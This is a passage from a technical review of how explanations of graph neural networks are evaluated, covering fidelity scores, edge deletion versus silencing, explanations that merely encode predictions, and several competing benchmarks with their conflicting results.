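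The researchers used the necessity scores to rank GradCAM heatmaps with different amounts of noise. A correlation of −1 meant a perfect ranking. Robust Fidelity got 0.20 and F-Fidelity got −0.60, but on another set of images both got −1. The main experiments did not include graphs, so they do not show how much F-Fidelity improves on Robust Fidelity on graphs.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the necessity version of their score rises as an explanation grows until it includes all of the most important parts, and eventually falls as more parts are added. One of these assumptions is that the explainer ranks the parts correctly. When the right size for an explanation is unknown, a tester could look for this peak to estimate it.

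### Two ways to remove an edge

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that "deleting" an edge can mean two different things. The tester can take the edge out of the graph, so that the network recomputes everything that depends on the graph's connections, or leave the edge in place and set the message it carries to zero.

Suppose a node receives the messages 3, 6 and 9 from its neighbours and averages them, which gives 6. The tester then removes the first two edges:

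- **Deletion:** one neighbour remains, so the average is 9/1 = 9.
- **Silencing:** the node still has three neighbours, two of which send zero, so the average is (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3.

Deleting the two edges raises the node's value by 3, while silencing them lowers it by 3. If this value were the network's output, the edges would have a necessity score of −3 by deletion and +3 by silencing. The removed messages contribute nothing in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the remaining message, which counts in full after deletion but only for a third after silencing.

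Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same output if every layer of the network meets two conditions:

1. Adding a message of zero never changes the combined message. A sum meets this condition, but an average does not.
2. The weight on each message does not depend on which other edges exist.

The final step must also depend only on the nodes' final values. In the example, a node that added its messages would go from 18 to 9 either way.

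The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because two violations can cancel out. If a node multiplies each message by its number of neighbours and then averages, the result is the sum of the messages. Suppose a node has three neighbours, and we remove two of their messages, leaving one with value 9. Deletion gives (1 × 9)/1 = 9, and silencing gives (0 + 0 + 3 × 9)/3 = 9.

Of the three common architectures in the study, only GIN meets both conditions, because it adds up messages without weighting them. GCN weights each message by the number of connections each of the two nodes has. GATv2 uses attention weights that sum to one across a node's incoming edges, so deleting one edge increases the weights on the rest.

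### When the explainer and the test use the same method

Many explainers also remove edges while ranking them, so the same ambiguity affects their rankings. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges, both of which gradually increase each edge from zero to full strength. One version does this before the network computes its weights, which imitates deletion, and the other does it afterwards, which imitates silencing. The researchers tested both versions' rankings by deletion and by silencing.

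They used nine datasets in which the network classifies whole graphs, four artificial and five real. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained networks with two to five layers, using ten random seeds for each depth, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. They removed the top-ranked 10% to 50% of edges, measured how far the network's raw score for its predicted class fell, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that removing these edges lowered the score more.

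GIN served as a control. On all nine datasets, the two tests agreed to within 0.00001, as the proof predicts. After the researchers excluded networks that had barely learned their task, 11 combinations with GCN or GATv2 remained. These are five of them:

| Dataset and architecture | Lead of the deletion-based ranking when tested by deletion | Lead of the silencing-based ranking when tested by silencing |
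|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

In nine of the 11 combinations, the deletion-based ranking won the deletion test and the silencing-based ranking won the silencing test. In a tenth, Synth-Dist, the silencing-based ranking won both tests, but by 0.11 under deletion and 1.24 under silencing. In these 10 combinations, the size of one ranking's advantage over the other depended on the test. For BA-2Motifs, the evidence was too uncertain to show such a dependence.

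The results for GNNExplainer were less consistent. The PyTorch Geometric version, which works by silencing, produced rankings that scored differently under the two tests in seven of the 11 combinations. But when the researchers built a deletion-based version, each version did better than the other on the test matching its method in only four combinations. Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave a quite different ranking, which makes this comparison harder to interpret.

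Other choices also affected the results. On BA-2Motifs with GCN, GNNExplainer's rankings scored higher under silencing when the researchers measured the raw score, but higher under deletion when they measured the probability. A network sends messages in both directions along an edge, and the main analysis removed each direction separately. When the researchers removed both directions together, the advantage depended on the test in all 11 combinations.

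The right method depends on the question. A chemist who wants to know what the network would predict without a certain bond needs deletion, while an engineer who wants to know how much the prediction depends on a particular message needs silencing. Both methods can cause distribution shift, since deletion may create an impossible molecule and silencing may cause internal computations that never occurred in training. Di Mauro and colleagues ask researchers to state which method they used, which output they measured and what they removed, and to run both tests when their question does not determine the method.

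Fidelity scores are usually defended as a way to compare explainers under one shared procedure. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), for example, acknowledges distribution shift but uses both scores for this purpose. A shared procedure is fairer than separate ones, but it can still favour explainers that remove edges in the same way as the test.

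### Scores that ignore irrelevant edges

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that faithfulness metrics for graphs are not interchangeable. The metrics differ in how they measure a change in output and in which alterations they allow, such as deleting all or part of what lies outside the explanation, or replacing it with part of another graph. The paper proves that, for some networks and graphs, switching the allowed alterations can move a score from one end of its range to the other.

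Their experiment shows a milder effect. They measured the sufficiency of explanations from three networks on one artificial dataset. With one set of alterations, a network called LECI scored 81 and one called GSAT scored 78. With another set, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal could be due to chance.

Their criticism of necessity scores is more damaging. Suppose a network with one round of message passing classifies bank account A, and the payments form a chain from A to B to C to D. Only the payment between A and B can affect the result. One explainer marks that payment alone, and another marks all three. Deleting the payments marked by either explainer cuts A off from every other account, so both explanations get the same necessity score, although two thirds of the second is irrelevant.

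Robust Fidelity has the same flaw. If it deletes 30% of the marked edges, the payment between A and B has a 30% chance of being deleted, no matter how many useless edges the explainer adds. Azzolin and colleagues recommend deleting a fixed number of edges instead. With one deletion, the tester always deletes the relevant payment in the first explanation, but only a third of the time in the second.

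They tested this on GSAT by enlarging its explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. The necessity score from Robust Fidelity rose only from 18 to 21, while their own necessity score fell from 54 to 34.

They also prove that perfect faithfulness would be useless for some networks. An injective network never produces the same result from two different sets of messages, so every part of the graph can affect its output. If an explanation must include everything that could change the output, the only perfectly faithful explanation of the network's prediction is the whole graph. A useful explanation has to leave out parts that have only a small effect.

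### Minimal explanations with zero faithfulness

Self-explaining graph networks have two parts. An extractor selects a piece of the graph, and a classifier makes the prediction from that piece, which also serves as the explanation. This design seems to guarantee faithfulness, since the classifier receives no other input.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, worked out which explanations the usual training methods reward. They assume a network that always predicts correctly and an extractor that either includes an edge fully or leaves it out. Under these assumptions, the explanation that scores best in training is the smallest piece of the graph that gives the right label, which they call a trivial explanation.

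Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph contains any edges, and the graph is a triangle. Any one of the three edges is a trivial explanation. Deleting it leaves two others, so the prediction stays the same and the necessity score is zero. Azzolin and colleagues define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency, 2ab/(a + b), which is zero whenever either is zero, so the explanation has zero faithfulness.

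This result partly reflects a flaw in the score. One edge is enough to settle the question, just as "superb" can be enough to identify a positive film review that also contains "wonderful". Yet only an explanation with all three edges would get a necessity score above zero. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for tasks that depend on whether a motif is present, trivial explanations are the smallest ones that guarantee the prediction, whatever else from the graph is added back.

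Their other objection is stronger. A second rule returns yes only if every node has at least one edge. A single edge is also a trivial explanation whenever this rule returns yes, so a user could not tell the two rules apart. When the second rule returns no because one of three nodes has no edges, any single node is a trivial explanation, including either of the two that are connected to each other.

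### Explanations that only encode the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, describe a worse failure. In their example, the network must predict whether a graph has more red or blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, both irrelevant to the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier then only has to learn which answer the green and violet nodes each stand for.

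Such a network can be right every time even though its explanations never mention red or blue. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such solutions can be optimal for five well-known designs. A lender's network could similarly use a protected attribute without ever showing it in an explanation.

An explanation can get a good sufficiency score even when it is only a code for the prediction. Suppose a graph has five red and three blue nodes, and the network selects a green node as its explanation. If the tester keeps only the green node, the red and blue counts tie at zero, so the extractor selects green again. The prediction stays the same and the explanation passes. A necessity test can also be misleading, because removing the green node may change the classifier's output even though the node was only a code.

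To measure how often existing metrics miss such explanations, the researchers trained networks to give irrelevant explanations on purpose. Accuracy usually changed little. For GSAT on molecules, it was 79.6%, compared with 80.6% after ordinary training. They then allowed each metric up to 50 altered versions of every graph and recorded the percentage of these bad explanations that it rejected. These are the results for GSAT:

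| Data | Keeping only the explanation | Deleting the explanation | Deleting random edges outside it | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 49 |
| Handwritten digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21 | 5 | 70 | 94 |
| Film reviews | 51 | 19 | 14 | 62 |

Their own metric, the extension sufficiency test (EST), keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph, and records the largest change in output. In the example above, a tester who keeps the green and violet nodes and adds back two blue ones will see the prediction change, which shows that the network was counting blue nodes.

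EST still missed about half of the bad explanations of the coloured graphs, although it caught more when the researchers allowed more attempts. It can also reject a good explanation, because some of the partial graphs may disrupt the network's prediction just because they are unusual. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider approving a misleading explanation worse. EST also doesn't penalise explanations for including irrelevant parts of the graph. After ordinary training, GSAT marked the entire graph as its explanation for film reviews, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

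Networks also gave bad explanations without being deliberately trained to, when the researchers tuned them to give short ones. One network, SMGNN, classified digits with about 87% accuracy but marked background pixels as its explanation. EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations, while the ordinary sufficiency test rejected 69%. GSAT, which has a similar design and also had good accuracy, marked the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations.

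The researchers also trained networks to give explanations that closely matched human annotations while relying on other features. So for self-explaining networks, comparing explanations with an answer key can't replace these tests.

### Scoring explanations by performance on new data

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, avoid deletion altogether. They reason that an explanation that identifies the real cause of a label should help a new network cope with unfamiliar graphs. They extract the most common pattern from an explainer's output and train a new network with a penalty for responding to nodes outside that pattern. They then test the network on graphs that differ from the training graphs, for example on heavy molecules after training on light ones. The score is

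(accuracy with guidance − accuracy without it) / accuracy without it × 100%

If guidance raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the score is 5%. The researchers trained 11,200 networks on two artificial and two molecular datasets, using four architectures and eight explainers.

Guidance from known answers gave a positive score in all 32 cases in the paper's main results table, from 0.01% to 10.58%. These scores are biased upward because each is the best of three comparisons. If guidance did nothing and each comparison were equally likely to come out positive or negative, the best of three independent comparisons would be positive 87.5% of the time. All 32 would then be positive only about 1% of the time, so the result is still some evidence that correct guidance helps. However, the table covers only one architecture, and guidance made another architecture worse in some of the tests on molecules.

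The scores for actual explainers are harder to use. On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because the extracted pattern was often a three-node path. Such paths occur everywhere in these graphs, so no node counted as irrelevant and the guidance had no effect. On the mutation data, most explainers scored above zero, but well below the known answers.

Even a perfect version of this score would not measure faithfulness. Suppose a network makes its predictions by detecting a nitrogen atom that usually occurs next to the group of atoms that causes toxicity. A faithful explainer would mark the nitrogen and so guide the new network towards the same shortcut, which would fail on molecules where the nitrogen and the toxic group do not occur together. An explainer that ignored the original network and marked the toxic group would score higher. A chemist looking for the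 cause of toxicity might prefer that explainer, but an engineer who needs to find out why the original network fails on new molecules would need the faithful one.

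## Competing graph benchmarks and why none is standard

Planted motifs and edge deletion both have serious faults as tests of graph explainers, so several groups have built larger benchmarks that combine different tests. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, wrote that the field had no standard benchmark and offered their own set of datasets, explainers and metrics. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in a survey with the same main title, compared explainers on real data and added a new metric. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (September 2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, wrote that the field still lacked standard benchmarks.

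### Four benchmarks from 2022 to 2024

In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) combined necessity and sufficiency into one number, the characterization score. They tested only networks that classify nodes. On artificial graphs, the best method was personalised PageRank, a random-walk rule that doesn't use the neural network at all, probably because the planted motif lies next to the node being classified. On more complex graphs, gradient methods did better.

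*BAGEL* covers both nodes and whole graphs, with nine explainers and four kinds of network. Besides the test with decoy edges, it measures faithfulness, the size of explanations, and agreement with people. It found no clear winner, and the ranking of the explainers changed from one test to the next. One test on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, kept the features an explainer marked and randomised the rest. A GCN's predictions stayed the same 71% of the time with GNNExplainer and 15% with the plain gradient. The gradient did better on film reviews turned into graphs of words. When only the highest-scoring words were kept, the GCN's probability for its original answer fell by 0.02 with the gradient and by 0.56 with GNNExplainer.

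Even two measures of the same property disagreed. The researchers compared the explainers' scores with the words people had marked as justifying each review's rating. GradCAM agreed best with people on all four networks when the researchers used its scores directly (area under the precision-recall curve of 0.67), but came last on all four when they counted every word with an above-average score as marked.

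In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested seven ordinary explainers and four counterfactual ones, which look for the smallest change to a graph that would change the prediction. No ordinary explainer was best on every dataset. RCExplainer, for example, did very well on one set of molecules but poorly on graphs of film collaborations. The researchers recommend RCExplainer or GNNExplainer to users who want a small piece of the graph that preserves the prediction.

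However, GNNExplainer was the least stable method when Kosan and colleagues reran each explainer with different random seeds and compared the top ten edges. On the film collaborations, two runs of GNNExplainer shared only about three of the ten edges. The explanations still preserved the prediction about equally well, so several different sets of edges must have worked. When Kosan and colleagues removed the explanations from the graphs and retrained the network, it often predicted about as well as before.

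*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of networks, with twelve explainers, eight architectures and six datasets with planted answers. The best explainer depended on the dataset and on whether the measure was agreement with the planted answer or the effect on the prediction. For networks that classify whole graphs, SubgraphX had the best average across architectures on both measures. GIN was the hardest of these networks to explain and GCN the easiest. The researchers suspect this is partly because most developers designed and tested their explainers on GCN.

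### AIM and the tests in 19 earlier papers

All four benchmarks mainly compare explainers. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, published in May 2026, presents a framework called AIM for comparing explanations of different networks as well. This is useful for networks that produce their own explanations, because changing the explanation method then means changing the network. AIM has ten metrics:

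- **Accuracy (two metrics):** agreement with known answers, for single predictions and for the whole model.
- **Single predictions (five metrics):** sufficiency, necessity, stability after small changes to node features, stability after small changes to edges, and agreement between repeated runs.
- **Whole models (three metrics):** whether altering the nodes or edges of the patterns a network has learned changes its explanations of single predictions, and whether those patterns duplicate each other.

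A fall of 0.3 in the raw output may be large for one network and small for another, so AIM counts changed predictions instead. To measure sufficiency, a tester keeps the explanation, keeps each remaining node with 50% probability, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Keeping some of the other nodes also reduces distribution shift.

The paper lists what 19 earlier works on graph explanations measured. Most of them introduced an explainer, and a few were benchmarks or comparisons:

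| Property | Papers that measured it |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 16 |
| Agreement with known answers | 11 |
| Size of the explanation | 10 |
| Necessity | 7 |
| Robustness to small changes | 3 |
| Consistency between runs | 2 |

Only two of the 16 papers that measured sufficiency accounted for distribution shift, and only five of the 19 compared explanations across different networks. Papers in the same row may have used different formulas.

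The AIM researchers used their metrics to test whether networks designed to be interpretable have better explanations than ordinary ones. On BA-2Motifs, explanations of GIN, an ordinary network, scored 0.51 for overlap with the known answers. Explanations of three networks that compare each graph with learned patterns scored 0.49, 0.33 and 0.33. Altering those patterns often had little effect on the explanations of single predictions, so the networks may not have relied much on the patterns. The researchers then designed a network called XGKN, whose explanations scored 0.50.

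These scores are probably too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off for turning importance scores into marked nodes using the same metrics they then reported. They picked the cut-off that agreed best with the known answers or, where no answers existed, gave the best necessity and sufficiency. AIM also deliberately leaves out explanation size, so an explainer that marks the whole graph would always pass its sufficiency test.

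### A benchmark without known answers

In *Measuring What Matters* (July 2026), Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues published a benchmark that needs no known answers. Several of them work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and they wanted a test that would also work on a company's private data. They generated about two million explanations with eight explainers on ten tasks. In each task, a network predicts a class or a number for a node or an edge.

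Their main score, pertinence, compares an explainer's ranking with random rankings. The tester deletes edges from the top of the explainer's ranking until the prediction changes, up to a maximum of 100, and records the network's output after each deletion. The tester then deletes the same number of edges in many random orders. Pertinence is

average over the random orders of (steps at which the explainer's order gives the lower output) / (all steps)

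Suppose a network gives a payment a 0.90 probability of being fraudulent, and its prediction changes once the probability falls below 0.50:

| Edges deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer's order | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| One random order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The explainer's order gives the lower output at three of the four steps, so its pertinence against this random order is 0.75. For node features, the tester replaces values with those of a typical example from another class instead of deleting anything.

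Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a random explanation and advise users to reject anything lower. But a tie counts as a loss, as at the second step above. If 20% of the steps are ties, a random ranking scores (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.40 on average, so an explanation that scores 0.45 would be better than random. They acknowledge that ties lower the scores, but their fixed thresholds don't correct for this.

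These are some of the average pertinence scores for the classification tasks:

| Explainer | Nodes: features | Nodes: edges | Edges: features | Edges: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

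The first word in each heading is what the network classifies, and the second is what the explainer scores. The simple Input × Gradient method matched or beat the more complicated ones, except that Integrated Gradients was occasionally slightly better, though it took about 100 times as long. No explainer was best on every task and measure.

The comparison included only two explainers designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and GraphMask. Nerini and colleagues required every explainer to handle nodes and edges, predict classes and numbers, score both features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. These rules excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX, and the researchers acknowledge the resulting selection bias. Their results therefore don't show that Input × Gradient is better than SubgraphX, which did very well in Longa and colleagues' study.

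The test may also disadvantage GNNExplainer, which looks for parts that are enough to preserve the prediction. Pertinence gives higher scores to explainers that find parts whose removal damages the prediction.

### Opposite results for the same explainers

On Cora, Input × Gradient did no better than an empty explanation in the faithfulness test of *BAGEL*, an earlier benchmark. The GCN's prediction stayed the same 15% of the time with either one. Nerini and colleagues also used GCNs and included Cora among their datasets.

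The way the two tests use attributions probably explains much of the difference. BAGEL mixes each feature's real value with a random one in proportion to the feature's score, so a feature with a score of 0.02 keeps 2% of its real value and the other 98% is noise. Pertinence uses only the ranking of the scores. Multiplying two features' scores of 0.02 and 0.01 by 50 wouldn't change their pertinence, but it would preserve far more of the input in BAGEL's test. This change is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know which feature mattered most.

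Results for counterfactual explainers also conflict. CF² outperformed CF-GNNExplainer in the paper that introduced it, but Kosan and colleagues found the opposite. CF² has a setting that balances finding parts of the graph that preserve the prediction against finding parts whose removal changes it. The original paper used a mixture of the two goals, while Kosan and colleagues used only the second. They expected this to make CF² better at finding counterfactuals, but it didn't.

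Villia and colleagues later tested both methods on Tree-Cycles, where the known answer is a ring of six nodes:

| Explainer | Changed edges that belong to the ring (Kosan and colleagues) | Changed edges that touch the ring (Villia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 100% | 59% |
| CF² | 75% | 98% |

The different definitions can't explain why CF-GNNExplainer did so much worse in the later study. The later definition is more lenient, because every edge that belongs to the ring also touches it. The studies must have differed in something else, such as the trained network, the nodes they explained or the explainer's settings.

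Villia and colleagues also compared newer methods that can add edges as well as delete them. Their results for graphs of Twitter posts, which have about 20 edges each, show how hard it is to choose a winner:

| Method | Share of graphs whose prediction it changed | Average number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 18.3 |
| D4Explainer | 82% | 8.2 |
| Random search | 44% | 1.4 |
| CF² | 1% | 1.6 |

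GCFExplainer always changed the prediction, but it altered nearly as many edges as the average graph contains. CF² averaged very few edits, but only over the 1% of graphs on which it succeeded, which were probably the easiest ones. CF² would therefore rank near the top of a benchmark based on the number of edits and last in one based on success.

The random search tries combinations of up to two additions and two deletions. Villia and colleagues include it as a reference point, and its edits touched the planted motif at least as often as any other method's on two of the four artificial datasets for graph classification. They nevertheless say that its edits often miss the motif. The newer methods therefore have no clear advantage over a simple search on small graphs, although the search becomes too slow on large ones.

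### Why no standard has formed

The six main benchmarks have too little in common for anyone to combine their results into one ranking:

| Benchmark | What the networks predict | Main scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and colleagues | Nodes | Necessity and sufficiency combined | PageRank best on artificial graphs, gradients on complex ones |
| *BAGEL* | Nodes and whole graphs | Faithfulness, size, decoys, agreement with people | No clear winner |
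| Kosan and colleagues | Nodes and whole graphs | Sufficiency, necessity, stability, realistic edits | RCExplainer strongest, but not on every dataset |
| Longa and colleagues | Nodes and whole graphs | Agreement with planted answers, necessity, sufficiency | Depends on dataset and score |
| AIM | Whole graphs | Ten metrics | Each network has different weaknesses |
| Nerini and colleagues | Nodes and edges | Pertinence, size, stability, time | Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients strongest |

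The most basic obstacle is the lack of correct explanations to test against. Benchmarks for graph prediction can become standard because their examples come with answers. One dataset in the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of prediction tasks, records whether each of 41,127 molecules inhibits HIV. But it doesn't record which atoms are responsible, and no dataset could record in advance which atoms a future network will use. Kosan and colleagues used these molecules to test counterfactual explainers, but they could only measure how often the explainers' edits to a molecule changed the network's prediction and how many edits this took.

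Planting the answers, as Agarwal and colleagues do with their graph generator, doesn't fully solve this problem. Longa and colleagues trained networks to count star-shaped motifs attached to a random graph. The classes were one star, two stars, and three or four stars. When they removed the random graph and left only the stars, every network predicted "three or four", even for a single star. The planted stars therefore weren't enough to produce the right prediction. Distribution shift may explain this, or the networks may have counted stars by comparing them with the rest of the graph. Either way, an explainer could not score well on both agreement with the planted answer and sufficiency.

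Graph networks also perform different tasks, and a test that suits one task may not suit another. A necessity test deletes the part of the graph that the explanation marks. When a network classifies a node, the marked part may include that node, which would leave nothing to classify, so Longa and colleagues left out the necessity score for node tasks. An explanation for an edge task has to cover the surroundings of both endpoints. Nerini and colleagues tested no networks that classify whole molecules, so their ranking is of little use to a chemist who works with one.

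Explainers also return different things, such as edge scores, node scores, sets of nodes or edited graphs. To compare them, researchers have to convert one form into another, and the conversion can decide the result. Longa and colleagues give each node the average score of its edges, while *BAGEL* splits each edge's score equally between the two nodes it connects. Suppose node A has one edge with a score of 0.6, and node B has four edges with scores of 0.4 each:

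- **Averaging:** A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, so A ranks first.
- **Splitting and adding:** A gets 0.6/2 = 0.3 and B gets 4 × 0.4/2 = 0.8, so B ranks first.

The explainer's output is the same in both cases. Some outputs can't be converted at all. For example, if a counterfactual explainer adds an edge, a ranking of the existing edges can't include it.

Self-explaining networks need different tests from post-hoc explainers. A researcher can apply several post-hoc explainers to the same trained network, so any difference in their scores must come from the explainers or from chance. Two self-explaining networks may get different scores because one gives worse explanations, or because it solves the task in a way that is harder to explain. AIM makes the scores more comparable but can't separate these two causes.

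Finally, researchers who publish a new explainer or benchmark often write new rules for testing it. Longa and colleagues complain that this makes results hard to compare, and Villia and colleagues add that most papers compare a new method only with a few popular ones, which may not be the strongest. The AIM researchers tested their new network with their own metrics. Nerini and colleagues built their metrics on older ideas, but they can't release their software because it belongs to a company. Other researchers can reimplement the metrics from the published descriptions or ask for parts of the code, but this is a poor basis for a common standard.

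### What an agreed protocol could change

An agreed protocol could remove many of these obstacles, and it requires no new discovery. Researchers could publish trained networks along with the exact nodes or graphs to explain, which would help settle conflicts like the one over CF². They could fix the rule for converting edge scores into node scores, define what it means to remove an edge, and use one set of names for the fidelity scores. They could also require several random seeds and a comparison with random explanations, and report a counterfactual explainer's success rate alongside the size of its edits.

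A graph benchmark could use separate tracks for different tasks and outputs, as the MIB benchmark for language models does for circuits and features. Villia and colleagues mention a proposal for public competitions between counterfactual explainers. A graph competition could have separate tracks for nodes, edges, whole graphs, counterfactual edits and self-explaining networks.

Even if researchers agreed on a benchmark, they would still not know the correct explanations for real networks. The organisers could check the planted answers against each published network, but an explainer that did well on those networks might fail on one trained to predict the toxicity of real molecules.

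The organisers would also have to decide what counts as a good explanation. The AIM researchers leave out size because a short explanation may omit something important, while Nerini and colleagues reward explainers that need few changes to alter a prediction, because people can't inspect hundreds of edges. A bank employee with two minutes to review a suspicious payment may need the three most important connections, but an engineer looking for every way the network could be misled needs a more complete list, even if it is long.
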